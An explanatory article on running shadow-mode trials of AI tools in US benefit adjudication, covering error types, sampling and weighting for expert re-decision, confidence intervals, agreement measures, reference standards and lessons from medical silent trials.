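# Shadow-mode trials for predicting errors in AI benefit decisions before deployment

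## What is a shadow-mode trial of benefit decisions?

A shadow-mode trial is a test in which an AI system processes real benefit claims as they arrive, while caseworkers decide those claims as usual. The caseworkers do not see the system's outputs, and nobody acts on them. After enough cases, the agency compares the stored outputs with a judgment it trusts to estimate how often the system would have refused an eligible claimant, paid an ineligible one, or flagged an honest one for fraud. Hospitals run the same kind of test on diagnostic software, usually called a "silent trial".

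Benefits agencies may want AI because adjudication, deciding whether a person is entitled to a benefit under the rules, takes trained staff and a lot of time. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, new claims for American unemployment insurance ran at eleven to thirty-three times their level of the preceding months. The share of first payments made within three weeks fell from about 90 percent to nearly 50. Several states have since tried AI tools, but an agency that doesn't test a tool first may learn of its errors only from the people harmed by them.

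### One claim from application to appeal

A claim for unemployment insurance begins when a worker tells the state agency how and why a job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the worker's account. A caseworker, usually called an adjudicator, then checks whether the worker earned enough in the qualifying months and lost the job through no fault of their own. The worker must also be available for work and looking for it.

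An undisputed layoff needs little more than this. If the worker reports a layoff and the employer reports a dismissal for misconduct, the caseworker has to get more information from one or both of them. The Washington Employment Security Department's *When we have questions about your claim* describes a questionnaire that claimants generally have 10 days to answer. Several rounds of questions can take weeks, whereas a claim without complications takes two or three weeks from filing to first payment. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge. In Utah, according to the state's Department of Workforce Services, the judge may affirm, reverse or modify the agency's decision, and the losing party then has 30 days to appeal further.

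AI can be used at almost any of these points. At intake, software could separate plain layoffs from contested dismissals. New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more accurate information at the start of a claim, and it plans to automate the compiling of appeal records, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net*. For fact-finding, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool with Colorado's labor department that picks out topics for follow-up and drafts questions to the worker or employer (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Other systems summarise a file or flag a claim as possible fraud. Ho and colleagues identify three waves of state AI tools, starting with fraud detection and followed by chatbots and help with adjudication.

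A system could also issue the decision itself, but federal guidance limits this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) requires agency staff to make every fraud determination, because fraud depends on credibility and intent. It also bars states from establishing overpayments by automated system without staff input. The department still lists the letter as active.

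Some AI roles in this chain are easier to test in shadow mode than others. A flag or a yes-or-no recommendation can, at least in principle, be marked right or wrong. A reviewer has to read a summary to judge how good it is. A tool that drafts questions is harder still to test because nobody sends the questions in shadow mode, so the trial cannot show whether the answers would have changed the decision.

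### Four kinds of error

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) defines a wrongful denial in unemployment insurance as an agency's refusal to pay benefits to a worker who is entitled to them on the law and the facts. Winning an appeal repairs only part of the harm to the worker, since rent and food bills fall due while the appeal is pending. Such errors were common before AI was introduced. Over ten years, between 9 and 19 percent of all denials were improper. A 1998 federal pilot study estimated that the lost benefits equaled over 3 percent of all regular state benefits paid.

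A wrongful approval first costs the public fund money. The claimant may have to repay it later if the agency discovers the overpayment, possibly after the household has spent the money. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that once an agency has found a claimant eligible, payments continue until a new decision reverses the first, even if the employer appeals. A wrongly approved claimant therefore has income during the dispute, unlike a wrongly denied one. A wrongly denied worker who never appeals bears the whole loss and is missing from the appeal statistics.

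A false fraud finding does more harm than an ordinary denial. Besides losing benefits, the claimant may face a repayment demand, penalties, and seizure of wages or tax refunds. A fraud model's flag is only a suspicion, which staff are supposed to investigate before it becomes a finding. How many false flags become false findings depends on how well staff investigate.

A less familiar error is the premature decision. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a ruling issued before the file contains the facts that the law requires. The ruling may be a denial or an approval, so it can harm either the claimant or the agency. It may also be correct by luck, and a tally of final outcomes would then miss it.

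Afane and colleagues tested how often language models make this mistake by writing 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law and leaving critical facts out of 56 percent of them. They gave four commercial AI systems the statutes and the state's own guidance for caseworkers. On average, the systems correctly withheld a decision in only about 15 percent of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

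Telling the models to hold back when facts were missing raised GPT 5.2's accuracy from 30 to 90 percent on incomplete cases but lowered it from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones. In an agency, that drop would mean needless questions and delay for people whose files were already in order. A procedure that made the model list each legal requirement and check it against the facts before ruling did better, with 89 percent correct on both kinds of case. These were constructed cases with cleanly removed facts, so the percentages do not carry over to real files, where information is more often vague or contradictory than absent.

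### Counting false positives and false negatives

For a fraud model, a false positive is a correct claim that the model flags, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that it misses. The table uses an invented example of 10,000 claims, of which 200 are incorrect.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claim | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
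| Correct claim | 480 (false positives) | 9,320 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is 160 out of 640, or 25 percent. The other three-quarters of flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags, which is 480 out of 9,800, or about 5 percent. A vendor would presumably rather quote the false positive rate than the precision. Overall accuracy is even less useful here, because the model classifies 94.8 percent of claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98 percent correctly.

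Precision also depends heavily on how common incorrect claims are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were incorrect, and the same model still caught 80 percent of them with the same false positive rate, precision would rise to about 80 percent. A precision figure measured in one office or year may therefore not hold in another. Ho and colleagues cite a 93 percent error rate for fraud accusations by Michigan's automated system, which amounts to a precision of 7 percent.

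The 9 to 19 percent quoted above is a share of denials, so it does not measure what fraction of eligible applicants an agency turned away. It comes from a federal audit programme described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each year, every state samples 150 denials of each of three types (too little past earnings, the reason the job ended, and other conditions such as not looking for work), and investigators rebuild each claim from verified information. Their finding is the reference standard, meaning the judgment treated as correct when errors are counted. A shadow-mode trial also needs a reference standard. If the AI may also answer "more facts needed", the table needs a third column, and the reference standard has to identify which files were incomplete at the time.

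### Three conditions, and how other tests differ

A test is a shadow-mode trial if the cases are live, the AI's outputs stay hidden from the people who decide, and the outputs don't affect claimants.

Live cases are current claims, including any with missing documents, odd wording or new employers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes the equivalent point about hospitals, where shadow-mode data reflect the true mix of cases and working conditions, while older training data may not. Hiding the AI's outputs from caseworkers keeps their decisions independent. If caseworkers were shown a recommendation and asked to ignore it, nobody could tell afterwards whether they had.

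The third condition is needed as well as the second because an output can affect a claimant without going through the caseworker. If a hidden fraud score automatically triggers a payment hold or a referral to an investigator, the test is no longer a shadow trial.

| Test | Cases | Do caseworkers see the output? | Effect on claimants | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past, already decided | No | None | Agreement with past decisions or known outcomes |
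| Sandbox trial | Past or copied | Yes | None | How caseworkers use the tool under test conditions; their speed and quality |
| Shadow-mode trial | Live | No | None | The system's own errors on current cases, given a sound reference standard |
| Live pilot | Live, limited in number | Usually | Yes | Decisions, complaints and appeals in real use |
| Randomised live trial | Live, assigned by lot | In the AI group | Yes | The difference the AI makes to decisions and outcomes |

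Only the last of these has a built-in concurrent control, which is a comparison group that works at the same time and under the same conditions but without the AI. Researchers can add one to a sandbox trial too, and the Colorado project shows why they should. Magesh and colleagues had eight caseworkers write follow-up questions for 200 old claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, in random order. Quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing their source. In 90 comparisons between the model's unedited drafts and the questions originally sent, reviewers preferred the model's drafts 54 percent of the time and the original questions 31 percent. But AI-assisted drafts showed no clear advantage over the questions that caseworkers in the trial wrote unaided. These caseworkers were doing better work than was originally done on the claims, perhaps because they had more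 experience, had less time pressure, or knew they were being observed. An agency that had only the old files for comparison would have overestimated the tool's benefit.

### Where the practice comes from

Organisations have long tested new software by running it alongside the old system without acting on its output. An organisation replacing its payroll software, for example, may feed both programs the same data for a few months, pay people from the old one, and investigate every difference. Payroll differences are easy to resolve because someone can redo the arithmetic to find which program was wrong. When an AI and a caseworker disagree about whether a worker had good cause to quit, the agency has to settle a question of law and evidence, and the caseworker may be wrong.

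Shadow-mode trials are more developed in medicine, where they are called silent trials. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places them between building a model and testing it on patient care. It describes a model that used kidney ultrasounds of infants to predict which children would need surgery. Doctors treated the children as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. The model had done well on past images but was no better than chance on new patients until the team found and fixed the causes. *AI as an intervention* also recommends silent trials as groundwork for randomised trials, which are expensive.

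The terms for this design are not yet standard. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for it, and they launched an international consortium to write guidance. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, uses "shadow mode" in the strict sense that neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the outputs. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from the same year, found that methods still vary and that no standard exists. Readers of trial results, whether from a hospital or a benefits office, should therefore check each of the three conditions rather than rely on the label alone.

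An agency runs such a trial to forecast how many people the system will wrongly deny, pay or accuse once its outputs take effect. The errors it counts during the trial affect nobody. Even a perfect count could lead to a wrong forecast, because after deployment caseworkers start to read the outputs and claimants start to be affected by the results. The question is when errors counted in shadow mode predict the errors that follow deployment.

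## How is a shadow trial run, and how are error rates computed from it?

Before the first claim arrives, the agency writes a protocol that sets out which system it is testing, which claims to include, who may see the outputs, how many claims experts will decide again, and what result would count as a pass. If the vendor updates the model during the trial, or a supervisor sees the scores, the final error count won't describe any system the agency could deploy.

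### Fixing the system and connecting the live feed

The agency first fixes the version of the model and, if the model produces a score, the decision threshold, which is the score at which a claim is flagged or refused. A lower threshold catches more incorrect claims but also flags more correct ones. If the agency chooses the threshold after seeing the results, it can pick a value that happened to suit those claims, and the model will probably do worse on the next ones. Kwong and colleagues set the threshold beforehand for the kidney-ultrasound model they tested. They aimed to catch 90 percent of the kidneys that would need surgery, because their clinical experts considered a missed case especially harmful.

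A trial of a language model has to hold more things constant. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents the model draws on change. In a benefits office, those documents would include the staff guidance and the statute, which a legislature may amend halfway through the trial. The same paper cites an argument that evaluating a frozen model once no longer suits systems that keep changing, and that trials should allow supervised updates. That may be right for monitoring a tool already in use, but anyone reporting an error rate has to say which version made the errors, so the agency should start a new count after any change.

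The live feed then gives the system each claim when it would arrive in real use, with only the data that exist at that moment. Backtests often include later data by mistake. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would soon use homelessness services. Early on, one strong predictor was whether a tenant's age was missing from the records. This predictor contained later information because the county's database overwrote ages in place, so a recorded age could mean that the tenant had dealt with social services after the prediction date.

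Researchers call this data leakage, and a live feed prevents it. The Allegheny team froze a model on September 1, 2022, used it to list the 100 tenants at highest risk, and did not change the county's usual process. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, close to the 20 percent the team expected from its corrected backtests.

A feed can also lose cases. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software, used at three institutions, for running silent trials in pathology. It searches for new cases on a schedule, gives each image and model version a unique key so that nothing enters twice, and records both failed and completed runs. Cases can go missing because the search overlooks them, the image is unavailable, or the computation fails. Results can also arrive too late to be useful.

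Benefit claims would have the same problems, and the lost claims would hardly be a random sample, because a system is more likely to fail on a handwritten letter or a badly scanned payslip than on a tidy online form. If the agency leaves those claims out, its error rate covers only the easier ones. The agency should report how many eligible claims reached the system, how many of those received an output, and how many outputs came before the caseworker decided.

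### Hiding the outputs and logging both decisions

The outputs go into a store that caseworkers, their supervisors and fraud investigators cannot open. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation, reviewed its AI outputs only afterwards.

For each claim, the log records the data the system received, the system's version, its output and the time. It also records the caseworker's decision, with the date and reason. If the agency later changes the decision, or a judge reverses it, the new result belongs in a separate field. Overwriting the old entry would recreate the Allegheny problem, since an analyst could no longer tell what anyone knew when the original decision was made.

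### Sampling claims for blind re-decision

The log shows where the AI and the caseworker differed, but not which of them was right. To find out, the agency needs a blind re-decision, a second decision by an expert who receives the file with the AI's and the first caseworker's results removed. Canada's immigration department uses similar blind checks. Claims on which the AI and the caseworker agreed should be mixed in with the disputed ones, or the experts will guess that every file is a hard one.

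Keeping the AI's answer away from the experts also prevents the AI from being graded partly against its own answers. A commentary on a veterinary study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects that the study took the majority opinion on each X-ray as the correct answer and included the AI's opinion in that majority.

The protocol must also specify which facts the experts may use. American auditors learned in a pilot that timing alone can change the result. According to the US Department of Labor's *BAM Questions*, an archived set of answers for state auditors, claims were often denied at first for too little past earnings, then approved once wage records arrived from another state or a federal employer. The auditors now wait two weeks before sampling such denials. An expert who sees the late records will mark the original denial as wrong, although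 it was correct on the file at the time. Experts can decide each case twice and record both answers, first using the original file to test the quality of the judgment, then using all the facts to test whether the claimant got what the law provides.

Their answers are not infallible either. For tasks on which experts often differ, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several.

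### From the sample to the whole caseload

Suppose a trial covers 10,000 claims, each of which can only be paid or denied. The AI and the caseworker agree on 9,200 claims and disagree on 800. Experts re-decide 200 claims drawn at random from each group. They find the AI wrong in 110 of the 200 disagreements. Since only two results are possible, the caseworker was wrong in the other 90. Among the 200 agreements, the experts find 6 in which both were wrong.

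| | Claims | Re-decided | AI wrong in sample | Caseworker wrong in sample | Estimated AI errors | Estimated caseworker errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 800 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 440 | 360 |
| Agreements | 9,200 | 200 | 6 | 6 | 276 | 276 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 116 | 96 | 716 | 636 |

Each disagreement in the sample represents 4 claims (800 divided by 200), and each agreement represents 46. The 110 AI errors among the sampled disagreements therefore represent 440 errors (110 × 4), and the 6 among the sampled agreements represent 276 (6 × 46), for a total of 716. That is an error rate of about 7.2 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the caseworkers.

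Without the weights, an analyst would divide 116 by 400 and report an AI error rate of 29 percent. That is four times too high, because disagreements make up half of the sample but only 8 percent of the caseload. The U.S. Department of Labor weights its audits of denied claims in the same way, but groups them by week. States record how many denials they issued each week, so that each week's sample counts in proportion to that number.

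In this example, reviewing only the disagreements would miss all 276 shared errors, which are 39 percent of the AI's errors and 43 percent of the caseworkers'. It would, however, save expert time and cover the claims on which the AI would change something. Shared errors are also likely in practice, because a model trained on past decisions may have learned the office's habits, and a misleading document can fool both the model and the caseworker.

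The figure of 716 still combines wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. Where the AI and the caseworker disagree, the two kinds of error can be separated by who denied the claim. If the AI would deny a claim that the caseworker paid, and the AI is wrong, its error is a wrongful denial. If both wrongly deny a claim, comparing their decisions won't reveal the error. Most agreements will usually be payments, so a random sample of 200 may contain very few agreed denials. The agency can avoid this by sampling agreed denials and agreed payments separately.

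### How far off the estimate could be

A different random sample would have given a different total. For each group, the standard error of the estimated count, which measures its typical distance from the true count, is N × √(p(1 − p)/n), where N is the number of claims in the group, n is the number re-decided, and p is the share of those found wrong. This is 800 × √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 28 claims, for the disagreements and 9,200 × √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or about 111, for the agreements. The standard error of the total is √(28² + 111²), or about 114. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 224, so the interval for the AI's errors runs from roughly 490 to 940.

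Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the agreements, where one more error in the sample would raise the estimate by 46. Re-deciding 800 agreements instead of 200 would cut the margin to about 120. The formula is also rough when the count is as low as six. It gives an upper limit of about 490 shared errors, while methods designed for small counts give a limit as high as 590, so the upper end of 940 is probably too low.

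The comparison between the AI and caseworkers depends only on the claims where they disagreed, because errors they share cancel out. The AI made an estimated 80 more errors than the caseworkers, but the margin is about 110, so it might make anywhere from 30 fewer to 190 more. The trial therefore does not show which is better. Re-deciding the other 600 disagreements would settle this for these 10,000 claims, while re-deciding more agreements would not help. An agency has to decide early whether it mainly wants to know how many errors the AI makes or whether the AI makes more than the staff, because the two questions call for different samples.

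These margins account only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for mistakes by the experts or changes in the caseload after the trial.

### Rare errors and small groups

If the experts find no errors, the formula above gives a margin of zero, which cannot be right. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three": after n cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error rate that would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors in n cases. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n. If the experts find no errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 100 errors in 10,000 claims. Even one in a thousand may be too many for false fraud findings, and to rule out a higher rate, experts would have to re-decide 3,000 claims without finding an error.

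The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the error rate is near zero, as a sample audit report in the US Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File* shows. The report, for an invented "State ZZ", estimates that 0.76 percent of denials based on the reason a job ended were improper, plus or minus 1.48 percentage points. That range extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. The figures fit a single error among the 131 denials examined, for which an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 4 percent, well above the 2.2 percent that the printed margin implies. For earnings-based denials, where errors are common, the interval of 11.55 percent plus or minus 5.95 points is wide but reasonable. Both estimates come from samples of about 130, close to the normal size for a state's yearly audit of one type of denial.

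Small groups of claimants raise the same difficulty. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes checks for bias across subgroups as a core requirement at the silent stage. But if 2 percent of claimants need an interpreter, a simple random sample of 400 claims would include about eight of them, and eight correct results are compatible with an error rate as high as 31 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 such claims, and a caseload of 10,000 contains only 200. It would have to sample this group much more heavily and run the trial for longer.

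In the kidney trial, Kwong and colleagues report that their final model caught every obstructed kidney among girls and among infants with swelling on both sides, with intervals from 100 percent to 100 percent. But the test data held only six obstructed kidneys from girls and one from an infant with swelling on both sides. Catching six out of six is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 40 percent, and a single case provides almost no evidence about the miss rate for infants with swelling on both sides.

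A sample that includes repeated observations of the same people contains less information than its size suggests. The 711 observations in the second kidney trial came from 202 children, and images of the same child tend to resemble each other. Unemployment claimants certify their eligibility every week, so 1,000 weekly claims from 100 people contain much less information than claims from 1,000 people. An analyst can account for this by treating the person as the unit of analysis.

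### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raw agreement is the easiest figure to produce because it needs no experts. In the example it is 92 percent, since the AI and the caseworkers agreed on 9,200 of 10,000 claims. The remaining 8 percent does not measure how often the AI is wrong, and its closeness to the AI's estimated error rate of 7.2 percent is a coincidence. An AI that copied every caseworker decision would reach 100 percent agreement and repeat all 636 of their errors.

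Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, adjusts the agreement between two reviewers for chance. Two reviewers who each approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the files. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa depends heavily on how common denials are. If the AI and the caseworkers each deny 20 percent of claims, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and the example's kappa is (0.92 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.75, which is good by the usual conventions. If each denies only 5 percent, chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.16, which looks very poor. Both cases have the same 800 disagreements and could have the same 716 and 636 errors. Kappa is useful for checking whether two experts apply the rules consistently, for instance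 before the blind re-decisions begin, but it doesn't measure how many claimants the AI would wrongly refuse.

### Applying pass marks set in advance

By the end of a trial, the agency has usually spent money and made promises, and it can make almost any result look acceptable. Setting pass marks in writing before the trial makes this harder. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends predefined stopping criteria for limited live rollouts, and the same reasoning applies to shadow trials, which come one stage earlier.

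The AI should pass only if the upper end of the interval is within the agency's limit. Suppose the agency had decided to accept at most 100 more errors per 10,000 claims than its caseworkers make. The estimated gap of 80 is under the limit, but the gap could be as large as 190, so the AI has not passed. Judging by the estimate alone would favour small, careless trials, in which a bad system is more likely to pass by chance.

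The agency needs separate limits for wrongful denials and false fraud flags, and for any group it has reason to worry about, because with a single overall limit, a drop in wrongful approvals could hide a rise in wrongful denials. It also needs to set a minimum share of claims that the system must be able to process. If the sample is too small to test one of these limits, the result for that limit is "not shown", and the agency has to collect more cases.

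### When the trial exposes a wrongful denial

In the worked example, experts find 96 wrong decisions by caseworkers that have already taken effect. Some deny benefits to people who are entitled to them and may be short of rent. Correcting these decisions before the trial ends need not break the rule that "nobody acts on the outputs", because the evidence of error comes from the experts and would be just as good without the AI.

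When the expert finds an error in the original decision, the agency should log it before correcting it. Staff lock the record of the AI's output, the original decision and the expert's decision, so that the error still counts after it is corrected. They then send the claim to the office that normally reopens cases, with the expert's reasons but without the AI's output, so that caseworkers don't learn what the AI produced. The log should also mark these claims, because the correction changes what happens to the claimant afterwards, and the lack of an appeal could otherwise be mistaken for a sign that the claimant was content.

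An agency may not always be able to correct a wrong denial. The US Department of Labor says that whether a state must reopen a denial its own auditors find wrong "depends on state law". The department has an audit code for denials that can no longer be changed because the decision is final, and it still counts them as improper. An agency planning a trial should therefore find out its deadlines for reopening claims and schedule the re-decisions to finish before them.

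The audits also report an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that the agency or an appeal corrected before the audit finished. In the State ZZ specimen, this lowers the improper rate for earnings-based denials from 11.55 to 10.55 percent. A shadow trial should use the unadjusted rate to judge the original decisions, and can add the adjusted rate to show how many errors existing safeguards correct.

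Even prompt correction fixes only the errors found in the sampled claims. The experts have identified 96 of an estimated 636 caseworker errors. The other 540 or so are among the claims that nobody re-decided. If the 96 have something in common, such as one misread rule, staff can search the rest of the caseload for the same problem.

### What hospitals have learned from silent trials

The kidney trial is the best-known silent trial to reveal a failure. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

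Kwong and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.90 on a held-back fifth of its original images. Its AUC fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidney observations. At the fixed threshold, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main fault was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEGs before the model read them brought the AUC to 0.85. *AI as an intervention* remarks that comparing the two patient populations beforehand could have saved time. That comparison would have found the difference in age, which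 was not the main fault. Running the whole chain from scanner to prediction exposed the problem. A benefits agency that replaces its scanning software or its online form could break a model in the same way.

The team had found the repair on the same images that gave the 0.85, so that score did not yet prove that the model worked. They retrained the model with the trial data added and ran a second silent trial on new observations, where it reached 0.91. An agency that repairs its system after a trial should likewise expect to run another.

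A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. At an AUC of 0.85, the repaired model flagged 98 percent of the kidneys that needed surgery, but also 68 percent of those that did not. In the second trial, it flagged 46 percent of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, but the decision for a claimant depends on which side of the threshold the claim falls.

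Many silent trials report little beyond technical measures such as the AUC or precision. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all 75 reported technical measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against a reference standard in the hospital where the trial took place, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also differed in why they ran a silent trial and what they disclosed.

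The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that were not clinically useful and others did the bare minimum. The consortium that McCradden and colleagues launched is now drafting guidance, and McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. For now, a benefits agency that models its protocol on a published medical trial could easily pick one that never compared the AI's outputs with an independent judgment.

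## Can caseworkers' decisions serve as the standard of correctness?

The easiest way to score a shadow-mode trial is to count every disagreement with the caseworkers as an AI error. But if caseworkers decide 12 percent of claims wrongly, an AI that made no mistakes would score only 88 percent. The size of this distortion depends on how often caseworkers are wrong, and the published figures on that are easy to misread.

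### How often caseworkers are wrong

Magesh and colleagues open their Colorado paper with two figures that do not measure how often caseworkers reach the wrong decision on eligibility. They write that 44 percent of food-stamp denials are incorrect, and that error rates in a federal workers' compensation programme lie between 20 and 40 percent.

The food-stamp figure comes from USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* (SNAP is the programme's official name). The national rate was 44 percent in fiscal year 2022 and 44.5 percent in 2023. This rate includes any fault in denying, ending or suspending benefits, such as a late notice or a skipped procedural step. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* says reviewers record an error when the notice is unclear, even if the denial was correct. In 2023 the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent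 of cases and "insufficient" in another 2 percent. Ho and colleagues more carefully describe nearly half of denials as "adjudicated improperly or without adequate notice".

An error rate of about one in six is still high. But an agency that used 44 percent as its human baseline could adopt an AI that wrongly refused twice as many people as its staff do, and still report an improvement.

The workers' compensation figure appears to come from *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The programme's managers had reviewed six district offices in fiscal year 2006. In five of them, more than 20 percent of the sampled payments were inaccurate or lacked documents to support the amount, and in one office the share was 43 percent. Most of these errors concerned how much to pay rather than whether to pay. A first payment without a second examiner's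 proper certification also counted as an error, even if the amount was right.

For the same programme and year, the Department of Labor reported that only 0.04 percent of the money was paid improperly. Its reviewers had examined 102 payments and found a single overpayment, of $228. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a share of payments and the other a share of dollars. GAO also points to a weakness in the department's method, which relied on information already in the claim files. If a claimant had gone back to work without telling anyone, the file would not show it. An expert who re-decides shadow-trial claims from the file alone would miss the same kind of error.

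Unemployment insurance has the best data on wrongful denials because of the federal audits, but error rates differ widely between states, which the national range of 9 to 19 percent does not show. O'Rourke reports that in 2023, 11 percent of denials for too little past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26 percent in California and 35 percent in Georgia. The state figures are rough because they come from samples of only 134 and 146 denials. California's auditors found some error in 97 percent of these denials, but most were failures to follow the procedure for checking a worker's more recent wages and did not change the result. A trial would therefore put California's human error rate for these denials at 97 percent if it counted faulty procedure, but at 26 percent if it counted only wrong outcomes.

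USDA put the payment error rate for food stamps, which counts both over- and underpayments, at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025. The Department of Labor estimated an improper payment rate of 14.41 percent for unemployment insurance in the 2024 reporting period. That estimate includes overpayments from every cause, so it can't serve as a caseworker error rate either.

### The same claim before a different official

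Another caseworker might have decided a claim differently even when no auditor would call the decision wrong. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2012) measured how much the choice of examiner matters in Social Security Disability Insurance, the American programme for workers whose health prevents them from working. State offices assign nearly all claims to examiners by computer, usually to whoever is next in line. Apart from exceptions such as terminal illness, strict and lenient examiners should therefore receive similar applicants, so if one approves far more claims, the difference comes from the examiner.

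Maestas and colleagues estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, whether they ever received benefits depended on which examiner first got the file. Younger people, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented in this group. The estimate takes appeals into account because the study linked applications from 2005 and 2006 to benefit records for up to six years after the first decision.

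The 23 percent is the share of applicants for whom the choice of examiner could change the outcome. It is not an error rate, because the legal test leaves room for judgment in some of those cases. But this variation makes agreement with caseworkers an unreliable measure. An AI that consistently applied a moderately strict standard would disagree with strict examiners about some applicants and with lenient ones about others, so its score would depend on which examiners decided the cases.

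The differences between officials aren't purely random either. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, 2023) found that lower-wage applicants benefit on average from assessors' discretion, but their outcomes also depend more on which assessor they get. Stricter rules for evaluating disability can reduce the variation, but not eliminate it.

An agency can cheaply measure how often its caseworkers disagree with each other by giving the same 100 or 200 files to two of them. If they disagree on 15 percent, then a 15 percent disagreement rate between the AI and the caseworkers doesn't show whether the system is good or bad. The AI differs from caseworkers no more than they differ from each other, but all of its disagreements could still be mistakes.

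### What else could serve as the reference standard

| Reference standard | Cost | Coverage | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Almost nothing | Every decided claim | Counts the AI's corrections as errors and hides shared mistakes |
| Quality-control audit | High per claim, but often already paid for | A small random sample | The audit's own definition of an error; facts found later |
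| Appeal result | Little extra | Only decisions that somebody contests | Who appeals; new evidence |
| Fresh expert decision | Expert time for each claim | Any sample the agency can afford | The expert's own mistakes; gaps in the file |
| Expert panel | Several times the cost of one expert | Usually a smaller sample | Training and habits that the members share |

The audit is probably the most underused of these. A state already investigates at least 450 denials a year, and if the shadow system processes every incoming claim, the log will include its outputs for the audited ones. This gives the agency a few hundred thoroughly investigated cases at almost no extra cost. But auditors may have learned facts that neither the caseworker nor the AI had. They also examine only the ground on which the agency refused the claim, so a worker they find had sufficient past earnings might still be ineligible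 for another reason.

A fresh expert decision suits the trial's question better because the agency can choose the sample and control what the expert sees. But experts also make mistakes. If an expert is wrong on 5 percent of claims, a flawless AI will appear to be wrong on 5 percent, so the agency cannot use that expert's decisions to show an error rate of 2 percent.

A panel helps if its members make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three experts is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no decision. The majority is right when all three are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), so it is right about 97 percent of the time. The gain disappears if all three learned the same misreading of a rule from the same manual.

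Discussion among the members can also make their decisions less independent. When GAO reviewed compensation files, a second analyst verified the first one's recorded answers, and the two discussed any differences until they agreed. This catches slips, but the second analyst started from the first one's conclusion. For a trial, it is better to collect separate written decisions before any discussion. A sensible way to limit cost is to have two experts decide each sampled claim and call in a third only when they disagree. If all the experts accept that either decision was defensible, the agency should report the claim separately and leave it out of the error count.

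### Why appeals mislead

Appeal results have the advantage that a judge has looked at the case and the agency has the outcome on file, but people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. People who were wrongly refused have more reason to appeal, but many lack the time or confidence, or don't know that they could win.

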